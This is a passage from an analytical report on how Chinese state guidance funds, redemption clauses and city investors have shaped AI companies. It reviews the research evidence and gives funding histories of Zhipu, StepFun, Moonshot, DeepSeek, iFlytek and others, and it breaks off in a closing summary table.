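Lawyers agree that most Chinese deals include such a clause, but their estimates differ, perhaps because each law firm knows its own clients' deals best. Lifeng Partners, in Shanghai, puts the share at more than 80% of venture and private equity deals, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted on Slashdot, which also says the clauses are relatively rare in US venture investing. Zhong Lun puts it at over 90% in Chambers' *Venture Capital 2026* (2026). Han Kun found the clauses in 91.5% of the deals it handled in 2023, according to Yue.

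Zhong Lun estimates that about two thirds of these clauses make founders personally liable. The risk is much lower for founders who raise money through an offshore company, usually in the Cayman Islands. Zhen Liu, head of Gunderson Dettmer's China practice, told Mergermarket that 99% of the offshore deals Liu had handled did not make founders liable for redemption, although a few dollar investors had begun to ask for personal liability. Founders therefore face this risk mainly with yuan funds, which hold most of the state money.

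For years investors rarely enforced buyback clauses, because profits on successful companies covered the losses on failures. They began enforcing them more often when the economy weakened and regulators tightened the rules for stock market listings in 2023. Yue reports that Shenzhen Capital Group sought lawyers for 41 lawsuits from the start of 2023, 35 of them over buybacks. Fund managers told Olcott that few founders could pay, but they sued anyway to show their government investors that they had tried to recover the money.

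Investors who sue seldom recover the full amount. Lifeng Partners found that courts sided with investors in over 82% of buyback disputes, but only 4.62% ended in full repayment, according to Caixin's *China’s PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024). Before a company can buy back its shares, it must notify its creditors and get shareholders to approve a formal reduction of its capital. Courts have been more willing to enforce buyback clauses against founders than against companies. Zhong Lun notes that founders who cannot pay face asset seizures, travel restrictions and credit blacklists, and that there is no personal bankruptcy law to clear the debt.

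Redemption clauses matter despite the low recovery rate, because a founder who could lose the family home has reason to avoid slow or risky projects long before anyone sues. The clauses also affect who gets funded. One executive at a yuan fund told Olcott that founders had to pledge their house and car, and that the fund had turned down a profitable, growing company because its founder refused.

Courts may also have given investors a reason to act quickly. In August 2024 the Supreme People's Court's newspaper published guidance on contracts that set no period for using a redemption right. It suggested that investors should use the right within a reasonable time of no more than six months. Wang argues that this encourages managers to demand their money before rivals do. But in 2025 a Beijing court declined to apply the six-month limit, saying that such commentary is not binding law. Gu, He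 and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Han Kun, point out that the Supreme People's Court's draft interpretation of September 2025 requires a "reasonable period" but sets no number of months. They had represented a founder whose investor waited two and a half years before demanding more than 200 million yuan, a dispute that ended in a settlement.

### How a 20-year fund comes to want results in four

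National guidance funds nominally last 15 to 20 years, but Wang found that the companies that ultimately receive the money face demands for results within three to five. Most of this shortening happens at the sub-fund. Li and Ban's interviewees put the typical horizon of a guidance fund at six to seven years, compared with 10 to 12 for public funds in Europe and South Korea. If a sub-fund lasts seven years and its manager spends the first three choosing companies, a company chosen at the end of the third year has four years before the fund must sell its shares, so the manager asks it to list by then. The parent fund can put the proceeds into a new sub-fund and remain invested for two decades, but the company still has to repay the old sub-fund on the shorter schedule.

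Redemption clauses therefore enforce the short investment horizon that the fund's life already sets. Their deadlines used to be longer. Kuang (2024), the founder of the venture firm Qiming, traces the clauses to early dollar funds in China, which typically let investors ask for their money back only after five years or more. Local officials' short postings add to the pressure, since they want a successful sale or listing before they move on. Several of Li and Ban's interviewees said that many technology companies need 12 to 15 years to mature. A four-year deadline suits an AI company that can sell a product quickly far better than one whose research may take a decade to earn a return.

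### Why state money came to dominate

Founders could avoid these terms if other investors offered better ones, but many of those investors have left. Wang reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. Dollar funds raised nearly 14% of new venture money in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025. China's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and disputes over US listings made it harder for foreign investors to sell their shares at a profit. In August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on US investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. Many firms had already split off or shrunk their Chinese operations when the restrictions took effect in January 2025.

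Private money inside China shrank too. Asset-management rules introduced in 2018 restricted the wealth-management products that had supplied much of it, and the shortage of listings later made it hard for funds to return money to investors. Zhong Lun found that fundraising was still difficult in late 2025.

The most detailed figures, from Zhizhong, China Merchants Bank and Cailian Press (2025), cover what institutions committed to private equity and venture funds as limited partners. New commitments fell from 2.07 trillion yuan in 2020 to 1.28 trillion in 2024, while the share from state-owned or state-controlled institutions rose from 80.3% to 88.8%.

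These figures imply that state commitments also fell by roughly a third, from about 1.66 trillion yuan to 1.13 trillion. Commitments from everyone else fell by about 65%, so the state's share grew. That share was already around 80% before the worst of the slump. This does not support the idea that new state money pushed private investors out in those years, although some may have stayed away because the state was already so dominant.

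Estimates of the state's share differ because they measure different things. Wang estimates that the state supplied 82% of new limited-partner money in 2024. Zhizhong's figure of 88.8% includes state-controlled banks and insurers; government funds and local state investment companies alone supplied just over half. The advisory firm Lighthouse Capital told KrASIA that state-backed limited partners contributed 20% of the money in yuan funds in 2014 and 41% in 2023, which suggests a much narrower definition.

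Counting deals instead of money gives an even lower figure. Han Kun (2026) analysed about 250 deals it handled in 2025 and found state-affiliated investors in nearly 40% of them, and in more than half of those where investors bought shares in a company registered in China. About 34% of the deals were in dollars. Dollar funds can keep investing money they raised years ago, so the collapse in their fundraising takes time to show up in deals. Han Kun also has many international clients, which probably raises the dollar share. AI software and hardware together made up 40% of its deals, up from 26% a year earlier, so some AI founders still had a choice of investors.

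### What the totals measure

Estimates of the total size of guidance funds range from about 6 trillion to 13 trillion yuan. Much of the gap exists because some estimates count what governments hope to raise, while others count what investors have promised.

| Amount (yuan) | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 13 trillion | Target size of 2,126 funds | August 2024 |
| 10.39 trillion | Target size of 2,023 funds, without infrastructure partnerships | End of 2024 |
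| 10.18 trillion | Target size of more than 1,800 funds | End of 2021 |
| 7.7 trillion | Committed capital of 2,178 funds, with infrastructure partnerships | End of 2024 |
| 6.61 trillion | Confirmed contributions, against a target of 12.84 trillion | 2022 |
| 6.44 trillion | Committed capital of the 2,023 funds above | End of 2024 |

Wang's figure of 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.07 trillion) is committed capital, measured by the funds' registered capital. Investors have promised this money but may not have paid all of it in. The figure also includes public-private partnerships that build infrastructure, which have little to do with investing in young companies. Without them, committed capital falls to 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62% of the remaining funds' combined target.

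A fund's target size is the least reliable guide to how much money companies can expect, because a city can announce a 10-billion-yuan AI fund long before anyone has promised the money. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* is the source of the 10.18 trillion yuan figure for 2021. Li and Ban cite the finding that only 26% of funds had finished raising money and reached their target size by that year.

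Another figure in circulation, $912 billion, is the amount invested, or about 6.6 trillion yuan at the exchange rate Wang uses. If it covered the same funds as the 7.7 trillion yuan of promised capital, about 85% of that capital would already have been invested. That seems too high, since many sub-funds were inactive in 2021 for lack of good partners. The two figures probably cover different funds and periods, so the difference between them is not the amount left to invest.

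Only part of these totals goes to AI. Wang reports that AI-related companies received nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital between 2000 and 2023. These companies are a much broader group than the handful of developers that train frontier models.

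## Does government investment make AI companies grow?

Chinese AI companies release much more software after a government fund invests in them, and private investors often follow. It is less clear whether government money causes the growth, because funds try to choose companies that would do well anyway. Most of the evidence also comes from small companies and ends by 2023.

### Tracing the money to 9,623 companies

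Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, assembled records of 1,863 government funds covering 2000 to 2023. They combined commercial databases of investment deals with China's company register, which lists each company's shareholders. They needed the register because 82% of the funds' transactions, and 73% of the money, went into other funds first. If a government fund owned part of a second fund, and that fund owned shares in a robotics company, the researchers linked the government fund to the company. They traced ownership this way until they reached a company that makes goods or services, or for at most four layers. This linked more than 90% of the money to 45,419 companies.

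The researchers classed a company as an AI company if its registered business description contained any of a set of keywords. These include machine learning and facial recognition, but also big data, robotics and automation, so a maker of factory equipment could qualify. About 1.4 million companies met this definition. Government funds invested in only 9,623 of them, fewer than one in a hundred. These companies received $184 billion, an average of about $19 million each.

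SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by a Stanford research centre, wrongly says that the AI money went to 1.4 million companies, which would be about $130,000 each. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's introduction also describes the investments as going to 1.4 million companies and gives the smaller number only later. The summary also calls the 45,419 companies that received money "investors", and it reports faster software growth at companies with local backers, but the paper compared their total software. Its other main figures match the paper.

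The paper describes its headline figure of $912 billion in one place as money invested in the decade to mid-2023, and in another as the funds' total capital. If the second description is right, some of the money may not have reached companies yet.

The researchers measured growth by counting software products. Chinese companies register new software and major upgrades with the government. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, had already used such records to study face-recognition companies. They checked the records against the stock market prospectus of one company, Megvii, and found all 103 releases listed in the prospectus. The records therefore seem fairly complete, but a count gives a minor app the same weight as a large language model.

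### Poorer provinces and weaker companies

Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and many poorer provinces have almost none. Government funds are spread across provinces roughly in line with the number of AI companies, and some poor provinces have more than their share. In those provinces, local funds also supply a larger part of the government money that AI companies receive.

Beraja, Peng and colleagues suggest that government funds reach founders whom private investors would never meet, because limits on migration keep some entrepreneurs away from the big technology centres. A less flattering explanation, which may also be true, is that the funds have to meet local reinvestment requirements.

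By one measure, government funds also choose weaker companies than private funds do. Compared with AI companies without venture funding, government-backed companies had registered about 1.1 more software products before receiving their first investment, and privately backed companies had registered 3.1 more, after adjusting for province and founding year.

However, Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, compiled 415,662 investments in all industries and found that government investors prefer more mature companies with more registered capital, and invest more heavily in manufacturing than private funds do. The two findings could both be true if many of the companies they choose are established manufacturers that write little software. These companies would look "weak" when measured by software registrations only because they had few software products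 to register.

### Faster growth from a lower base

The table compares AI companies that had each kind of funding with AI companies that had none. The last two rows also adjust for the company's age and its earlier software.

| Difference from companies without venture funding | Government investment | Private investment |
|---|---|---|
| Software products before investment | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Total software products by 2023 | +6.3 | +14.4 |
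| Growth in software products (percentage points) | +507 | +380 |

Government-backed companies grew by a larger percentage, but privately backed companies widened their lead. This can happen when the faster-growing companies start from a lower base. For example, a company that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500% and adds 10 products, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400% but adds 24.

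Much of the government funds' lead in growth rates probably comes from companies that started with very few products. In the paper's samples for comparing local and outside investors, government-backed companies had an unadjusted average of 5.6 products before investment and 19.5 by 2023, an increase of 251%. The average for privately backed companies rose from 7.2 to 24.1, or 237%. These growth rates are similar partly because some companies had both kinds of investor and appear in both groups.

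### Would the companies have grown anyway?

Suppose a company has two software products and would reach eight by 2023 without any help. A fund notices its potential and invests, and the company reaches ten. Another company also starts with two products, gets no funding and reaches three. Comparing the two companies credits the fund with seven products, but the investment added only two:

10 − 3 = (10 − 8) + (8 − 3)

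The first bracket is the effect of the investment. The second is selection, the difference that would have existed anyway because the fund chose the more promising company.

Adjusting for a company's age and earlier software removes part of the selection bias, but it can't account for what a fund learns from meeting the founders. The comparison group makes the bias worse, because almost any company able to attract venture capital would outgrow it. Across all 1.4 million AI companies, the average number of software products by 2023 was only 0.9, so most had probably registered none.

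The paper's own results suggest that selection is important. The local and distant companies that government funds chose had produced similar amounts of software beforehand, but the local ones had 1.7 more products by 2023. For private funds, the difference was 4.8. Beraja, Peng and colleagues infer that funds know things about nearby companies that do not show up in the data. If so, some of the growth after investment would have happened without the money, because the funds picked companies that were already likely to grow. Local funds may also give more help after they invest, for example by introducing customers, and the data cannot separate the effect of this help from that of selection.

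The researchers caution that more evidence is needed to judge whether the innovation justifies the investment and whether other policies would have achieved more.

### What fund managers think of government investors

Selection could also work in the opposite direction. If the best companies and fund managers avoid government money, government-backed companies will look worse than privately backed ones even if the money helps.

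Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, tested part of this idea with an experiment. The participants were managers of venture capital and private equity funds, not start-ups. In 2019 the researchers worked with Zero2IPO, a Chinese data company that also introduces managers to investors, to ask 688 managers to rate 20 profiles of hypothetical limited partners from 1 to 10. Managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

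The researchers randomly varied each investor's government ties, size, location and other traits, which separates the effect of government ties from the effect of size. Real government investors tend to be larger than private ones, so a manager might welcome them for their size alone.

Managers rated investors with government ties 0.11 points lower on average, compared with a typical score of about 6.4. The researchers calculate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid such an investor. The whole effect came from managers without any government ownership, and the best performers among them disliked government investors most.

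The level of government made a large difference. Ties to the central government lowered the rating by 0.33 points and provincial ties by 0.11. City ties raised it by 0.11, but this was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers surveyed 361 of the managers again in 2021, the managers named interference in investment decisions as the main drawback of government investors and local government support as the main advantage. A city can speed up permits and offer tax breaks, which may make up for the interference.

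The experiment therefore provides little evidence that good managers refuse city money. But it took place before the surge in buyback lawsuits and before state investors supplied almost 90% of new commitments, so attitudes may have changed. It also did not include founders, who bear the personal risk of redemption clauses.

Government-owned fund managers earned a median annual return of 23.5%, compared with 31.2% for private managers. Critics often blame poor choices or favouritism, while Colonnelli and colleagues suggest the gap arises because government investors want the best private managers but cannot always attract them.

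### Do private investors follow the government?

By 2023, 4,115 AI companies had received both government and private investment, and the government had invested first in about 71% of them. This figure leaves out another 5,508 companies that had government money but no private investment. A more useful figure is that 53% of a group of 6,679 companies that received government money before any private money later attracted a private investor.

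Neither number measures how many companies would have found private investors anyway. Government funds may simply invest at an earlier stage. They also put money into private funds, so the two kinds of investor are hard to separate.

Private investment was more likely to follow some kinds of government investment than others. Beraja, Peng and colleagues used indirect investment by an outside government, made through another fund, as the baseline. Compared with that baseline, private investment was 21 percentage points more likely to follow when the local government bought shares directly, 17 points more likely when an outside government invested directly, and 7 points more likely when the local government invested indirectly. The gap for direct local investment was larger for companies with little earlier software (23 points) than for those with more (14 points).

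The researchers conclude that private investors respond to the government's choice of company more than to its money. In China a company's prospects depend heavily on official support, and a direct investment shows that the company has that support. But officials may also invest directly only in companies that have already impressed others, in which case private investors would have invested anyway.

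Other evidence makes the first explanation plausible. In a companion survey, Colonnelli and colleagues asked 312 limited partners to rate fund managers. Having government investors already raised a manager's rating by 0.65 points, more than any other trait tested. Banks seem to react similarly. *Government Venture Capital* (2026), a study of one large bank's records, finds that companies borrow and invest more after receiving government venture capital, but not after receiving private venture capital.

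The strongest evidence that government investment draws in private money comes from changes in national policy. Cheng and colleagues studied the 2014 revision of the Budget Law, which restricted subsidies. Cities that had subsidised companies most heavily had the most subsidies to replace, so the researchers compared changes in investment in those cities with changes elsewhere. For each extra percentage point in a city's earlier subsidy rate, government venture investment rose by 0.4% after the reform. Private venture investment also rose.

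This design provides more convincing evidence than the order in which investors arrived, because the central government changed the law for reasons unrelated to any one company's prospects. But the same cities also cut their subsidies, so the study measures the effect of replacing subsidies with share purchases. That may differ from the effect of adding a new fund.

Fei (2018) found a similar pattern in a central government programme between 1999 and 2013. The programme raised local investment by both government and private funds and doubled the number of successful companies, with the largest effects in less developed regions. The government funds performed worse than private ones.

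### Fewer start-ups and doubtful patents

More venture capital does not necessarily mean more companies. Cheng and colleagues found that fewer companies started up in the cities most exposed to the reform, although the new ones had more capital. Isabelle Zhang found a similar result in a study of 280 cities, described in ECGI's *The Hidden Tradeoff in Public Venture Capital*. After a city set up a government venture programme, more companies started up in the industries the programme favoured, but fewer did in other industries, and the total fell. A programme may therefore help AI companies while making it harder for companies in other industries to raise money.

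The two studies disagree about innovation. Cheng and her co-authors found more patents and more citations to them. Zhang found fewer invention patents, which examiners review in substance, and more design patents, which get no such review. The studies compare different things, since one follows cities that lost subsidies and the other follows cities that adopted a programme. If Zhang is right, local governments are getting more design patents, which are easy to count, but less useful innovation.

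The same doubt applies to AI. *Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation* covers start-ups outside the core AI industry that received venture capital between 2010 and 2019. Those with government investors produced more AI patents than similar ones with private investors, especially in the later years, as national AI policy developed. Government investors may have steered these start-ups towards useful AI research, or the start-ups may have learned that AI patents please officials.

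### Police contracts and face-recognition data

Local governments also help AI companies by buying from them. The research on this is narrower than the research on venture capital, but it provides better evidence of cause and effect.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. A company that analyses video for a city's police can get access to huge numbers of faces, which it can use to train software for shops and other private customers. The researchers called a police contract "data-rich" if the city had an above-median number of newer surveillance cameras per person when it awarded the contract, and "data-scarce" otherwise.

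Companies that win police contracts differ from those that do not, so the researchers compared winners with each other. They measured how each company's software output changed after its first contract, then compared companies whose first contract was data-rich with those whose first contract was data-scarce. Both groups had the income and official connections that come with a police contract.

Three years after the contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released an estimated 1.9 more commercial products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 20% on their level before the contract. They also released an estimated 2.9 more products for government use, so work for the police had not crowded out commercial software. These companies and the comparison companies had followed similar paths before their contracts. The result also held without contracts from Beijing and Shanghai,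 and without those from a company's home province, where political ties should be strongest.

The study also shows how much growth alone can overstate the effect of government data. Companies released about 7.7 more commercial products in the three years after a data-rich contract, but companies with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 more. Attributing all 7.7 to the data would have given four times the study's estimate. The remaining 5.8 came from other benefits of the contract or from growth that was already likely. The venture capital study has no such comparison, so nobody knows how much smaller its 507% figure would be with one.

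### From small companies to frontier developers

Three of the seven frontier developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun, started only in 2023, the year the main data end. Counting software products would also be a poor way to assess frontier developers, because each may spend most of its money on a few models and its success depends on how good they are.

An average across 9,623 companies mostly describes ordinary ones. Government funds could help a typical robotics supplier without affecting which company trains China's best model. They could also fail with most companies but give one future leader the money it needed at a critical time, and that would barely change the average.

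Government backing is probably a less important signal for frontier developers than for other AI companies. It made the most difference to companies with little software to show, and Fei found the largest effects in less developed regions. Frontier developers are in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, where there are many private investors. Anyone can also test their released models against competitors' models.

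The money itself may matter more now, because training large models is expensive and founders have fewer alternatives to state funds than in the years most of these studies cover.

The findings on police contracts are the hardest to apply to companies that build language models. Face-recognition companies need images of faces, and the police have more of them than almost anyone. Language models learn mainly from text, much of which developers can collect from the internet. A city could still offer useful medical or administrative records, but there is no reason to expect the same 20% gain from them.

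## What part did cities play in the rise of the leading model developers?

Most of China's leading model developers grew with private money, and local governments bought shares later, if at all. Zhipu took money from at least seven local governments, some of it while the company was spending cash quickly. StepFun had Shanghai's backing in its second year. Moonshot was already worth billions of dollars when city funds invested, and DeepSeek's published list of investors includes no local government fund. Alibaba and ByteDance pay for their models with profits from their large existing businesses, so they had little need for local government money.

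### Zhipu's seven local backers

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. Its best-known early backers were private. Shen's *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing, Shenzhen government funds as shareholders* lists Alibaba, Tencent, the food-delivery company Meituan and two venture firms as major investors. The Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the city government controls, reportedly first invested in March 2024. By then Zhipu was earning more than 100 million yuan a year.

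On 1 November 2024 the Beijing fund took a 1.49% stake in Zhipu, and funds controlled by Shenzhen and by Hubei province also invested. The Beijing fund's stake probably cost around 300 million yuan, based on the 20 billion yuan valuation that Reuters reported for Zhipu in July 2024. The company register shows the fund adding only 465,090 yuan because it records the nominal value of shares, and investors in start-ups usually pay far more than that.

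Two events in January 2025 brought Zhipu and the cities closer together. The US government put the company on a trade blacklist, which probably made foreign investors warier of it. DeepSeek then released R1, and cities began competing to back AI start-ups. In March, a Hangzhou city fund was among the main investors in a round of more than 1 billion yuan. The same month, Huafa, a conglomerate owned by the city of Zhuhai, invested 500 million yuan, and Chengdu's high-tech zone invested 300 million. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Shanghai state funds invested $140 million, or about 1 billion yuan, in July. Hangzhou invested in Zhipu, a Beijing company, while its own leading developer, DeepSeek, took no outside money.

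Zhipu raised more than 8.36 billion yuan before it listed on the stock market. Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai supplied about 1.8 billion of that, or 22%, assuming they delivered all the money they announced. The total local share is higher because Hangzhou, Beijing, Shenzhen and Hubei also contributed.

The contracts are private, so what each city got in return is mostly unknown. Zhipu said the Hangzhou money would help it serve Zhejiang and the wider Yangtze River Delta. A Zhuhai newspaper quoted by Reuters said Huafa's investment was meant to develop Zhipu's GLM models and the business around them.

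Zhipu's accounts show little sign that the cities demanded heavy spending on showrooms and sales staff. Research made up 80% of the company's combined spending on research, sales and administration in the first half of 2025, and 88% a year later. Sales and administrative costs both fell. The cities may still have required Zhipu to spend locally on engineers and servers it needed anyway.

Zhipu also received government grants, which it disclosed when it listed, but they were tiny compared with the share purchases. Companies usually record grants under "other income", and Zhipu's other income from the start of 2022 to mid-2025 totaled about 36 million yuan, including items such as bank interest. If the company booked all its grants there, they came to less than half a percent of what it raised from investors. That figure would not include cheap computing from a city.

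### Who bought Zhipu's models

Governments can also help developers by buying from them. In its early years, Zhipu mainly sold on-premise systems, which run on the customer's own computers. Public bodies like these systems because their data stays in-house. Zhipu's other main business is selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers connect their software to the model over the internet and pay for each use.

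| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | On-premise | Open platform and API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| 2024 | 312 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| First half of 2025 | 191 | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| All of 2025 | 724 | 73.7% | 26.3% |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 13.5% | 86.5% |

ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, an analysis of the two companies' listing documents, reports that telecommunications companies accounted for 13.6% of Zhipu's on-premise revenue in 2025 and other public-sector customers for 29.4%. It gives the period as nine months, but its overseas sales figures match Zhipu's results for the first six. If the customer shares also cover six months, the two groups bought about 70 million yuan of systems in the first half of 2025, or 36% of Zhipu's total revenue.

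That was a large share, but much of it did not come from local governments. Centrally controlled state-owned companies dominate Chinese telecommunications, and ChinaTalk says Zhipu's second-biggest customer in 2025 was almost certainly the Ningxia branch of China Telecom. Private demand was also substantial from the beginning. *Deep in the Field of Large AI Models* (2026), a broker's report from GF Securities, found that internet and technology companies accounted for more than half of on-premise sales from 2022 to 2024.

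A year later, public-sector sales could no longer explain Zhipu's growth. According to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), revenue was five times as high as in the first half of 2025, while on-premise sales fell by a fifth. API sales rose from 29 million yuan to 825 million, mainly because programmers wanted models that could write code. The average API price roughly doubled by late August, and customers still bought more. Even if public bodies had bought every on-premise system, their purchases would have made up only 13.5% of revenue. Some public bodies also use the API, but local officials have little influence over which coding model millions of developers choose.

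Zhipu lost 2.07 billion yuan in those six months and still needed investors, but by then it could raise money on the stock market. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and China Daily (2026) put its market value that day at HK$57.9 billion, or about $7.4 billion. By June it was worth $95 billion. It was also planning a second listing in Shanghai to raise 15 billion yuan (Caixin Global, 2026), nearly twice what it had raised in all its private rounds.

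The listing also freed Zhipu from its investors' redemption rights. Until then, it had to record the investors' shares as debt, and at the end of 2025 its debts exceeded its assets by 8.1 billion yuan. When the rights ended in January, that debt became ordinary share capital, and by June its assets exceeded its debts by 4.4 billion yuan. If the listing had failed, investors might have demanded back billions of yuan that Zhipu had already spent on research.

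### MiniMax and StepFun in Shanghai

Shanghai's two frontier developers relied on the city to very different degrees. MiniMax sought less government money than Zhipu, according to ChinaTalk. Subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba were major investors before the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the game studio miHoYo also held shares. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority was the largest dollar investor in the listing, with $65 million.

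City money seems to have played a small part in MiniMax's rise. Its largest source of revenue was Talkie, an AI companion app, and the company reported more than 212 million users in over 200 countries and regions in the first nine months of 2025. A city cannot easily supply customers like these. MiniMax rented its computing from a changing group of Chinese and Singaporean suppliers.

StepFun, which a former Microsoft executive started in April 2023, is closer to a city-sponsored company. Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, which the city owns, and its funds were core investors in a round of several hundred million dollars in December 2024. Tencent and private venture firms also took part. StepFun raised another $717 million in January 2026, according to *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). Shanghai city and district funds again took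 part.

StepFun had already published models when Shanghai invested in December 2024. But it had few paying customers and several better-known rivals, so investing in it was riskier than investing in Moonshot in 2026. StepFun has not published how much of its funding came from Shanghai, so it is impossible to say how much smaller the company would be without the city's money.

### Moonshot and the late arrival of state funds

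Venture firms paid for Moonshot's first models, and Alibaba led a funding round of about $1 billion in February 2024. Tencent and the social media company Xiaohongshu also invested.

State funds invested in Moonshot much later. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reported in May 2026 that the telecommunications company China Mobile, the Beijing AI fund and a fund under Shanghai's state-owned Guosheng Group had become shareholders in a round led by Meituan's venture arm. Moonshot was already valued at $10 billion in January, and it had raised more than $3.9 billion since the start of the year.

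Lazarus lists Moonshot's January round among deals "anchored by state-backed capital", which would mean the state became involved earlier and played a larger role than Cheng describes. Cheng places the group of state funds in the later round and names a private lead investor. Cheng's account seems more reliable because it identifies the funds.

The state funds may have followed Moonshot's success, but national policy also made it harder for American investors to compete with them. Lazarus reports that in late April 2026 the NDRC told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to get clearance before accepting American money. A company that would have preferred a US investor might have turned to a Beijing fund instead. However, Moonshot had other potential investors in China, and by June its valuation had reached $30 billion.

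### DeepSeek's two rounds

Until 2026 all of DeepSeek's funding came from High-Flyer, the Hangzhou hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started. It had taken no outside venture capital (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*), and it had no guidance fund among its shareholders when it built R1. Hangzhou helped less directly, for instance through Zhejiang University, where Liang studied.

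When DeepSeek finally sought investors, Liang himself was the largest, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, Jiang (2026) reported in June in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Many earlier reports had predicted that the state would lead, and Lazarus incorrectly wrote in May 2026 that the lead investor was the national semiconductor fund known as the Big Fund.

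DeepSeek's first funding round raised about 51 billion yuan. *DeepSeek's Second Funding Round Completed* (Zheng, 2026) lists around 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL and 980 million from the central government's national AI fund. The fund's stake was about 0.28%, according to East Money's *DeepSeek's First Funding Round Completed* (2026).

The second round, which appeared in company records in November, was twice as large. It raised 105.5 billion yuan and valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to media reports. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount. Together, the two rounds raised about $23 billion, roughly as much as all Chinese AI deals in their peak year of 2021.

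State investors supplied 27% of the second round, up from 2% of the first, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. The list of investors suggests that the increase did not come from local governments buying stakes.

*DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Funding Completed* (Yang, 2026) lists the share that each of 31 investors holds in the partnership created for the funding round. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for 9.57%, so each percentage point is worth about 1.05 billion. At that rate, China Mobile and an arm of the broker CITIC Securities each put in 8 billion yuan, a fund linked to the insurer China Life 5 billion, and China Telecom 3 billion. Two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC added 2 billion, and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC 1.7 billion. The national AI fund invested another 1 billion directly.

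These sums total 28.7 billion yuan, or 27% of the round, so national state-owned companies and funds account for almost the entire reported state share. The clearest local link is the investment of about 1.5 billion yuan from one of the CICC vehicles, a joint fund with a steelmaker owned by Hebei province.

No investor on the list is identifiably a Hangzhou or Zhejiang government fund. Some local government money could still have come through the private funds' limited partners. Yang traced one of the largest funds, which invested 7.5 billion yuan, and found 13 listed companies among its backers, including a bubble-tea chain and a mining group. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for all the others. The memory-chip maker CXMT, which grew with heavy backing from the city of Hefei, also invested, according to Zhidongxi.

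DeepSeek's terms would have been difficult for a city to accept. In both rounds, nearly all outside investors invested without votes, through partnerships that Liang controls. People close to the second round told Yang that investors who asked for better conditions had almost no room to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure. Liang still owned an estimated 67.42% of the company afterwards, according to IT Home's *DeepSeek's New 100-Billion-Yuan Round Completed* (2026). Unlike most start-ups, a developer in this position can refuse a local reinvestment requirement or a redemption clause.

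### iFlytek and Hefei

The best example of early local sponsorship is an older company, iFlytek, which makes speech-recognition software in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province in eastern China. Students at the city's University of Science and Technology of China started it in 1999 and soon ran short of money. According to a story often told in the Chinese press, local officials then arranged for three companies from the area, including a refrigerator maker, to buy 51% of the company for about 30 million yuan.

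Support continued long after that rescue. iFlytek listed in Shenzhen in 2008, and China Mobile later became a major shareholder. Anhui province and the MIIT also built an industrial zone for speech technology in Hefei, with iFlytek at its centre.

By 2024 iFlytek had the largest share of China's revenue from large language models, at 9.4%, ahead of Zhipu at 6.6% and Alibaba at 6.4%. These figures, which ChinaTalk took from Zhipu's listing documents, measure sales rather than model quality. iFlytek could sell its model to schools, hospitals and government offices that already used its software. The market was small, at 5.3 billion yuan, so iFlytek's share was worth only about 500 million yuan.

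Hefei's officials backed iFlytek when its success was far from certain, and the company is still based there 27 years later. But iFlytek took almost nine years to reach the stock market, about twice as long as a typical fund now allows. iFlytek is also a famous success, and there is no comparable record of the start-ups that Hefei's officials rescued in the same years but that later failed.

### Two developers that dropped out

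Baichuan and 01.AI were once counted among the leading model developers, alongside Zhipu and Moonshot. The founder of the search engine Sogou started Baichuan in Beijing in 2023. In July 2024 it raised 5 billion yuan at a valuation of 20 billion yuan, equal to Zhipu's that month. Alibaba, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi invested, as did state-backed funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. During 2025 several of its founders left and the company narrowed its work to medical AI.

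Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, started 01.AI in 2023, also in Beijing. Within eight months it was worth more than $1 billion, with Alibaba among its backers. In early 2025 Lee said the company would stop training the largest models, and part of its team moved to Alibaba. Since then it has been selling business services, some based on DeepSeek's models.

Money from cities and from three of China's largest technology companies did not keep Baichuan at the frontier. Training costs were rising quickly, and DeepSeek was giving away better models.

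### Picking winners or joining them

The table lists the eight companies by when they are first known to have received local government money, with those that received none at the end.

| Developer | First known local government money | State share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | 1999, soon after it started | Partly state-owned | Largest seller of language models in 2024 |
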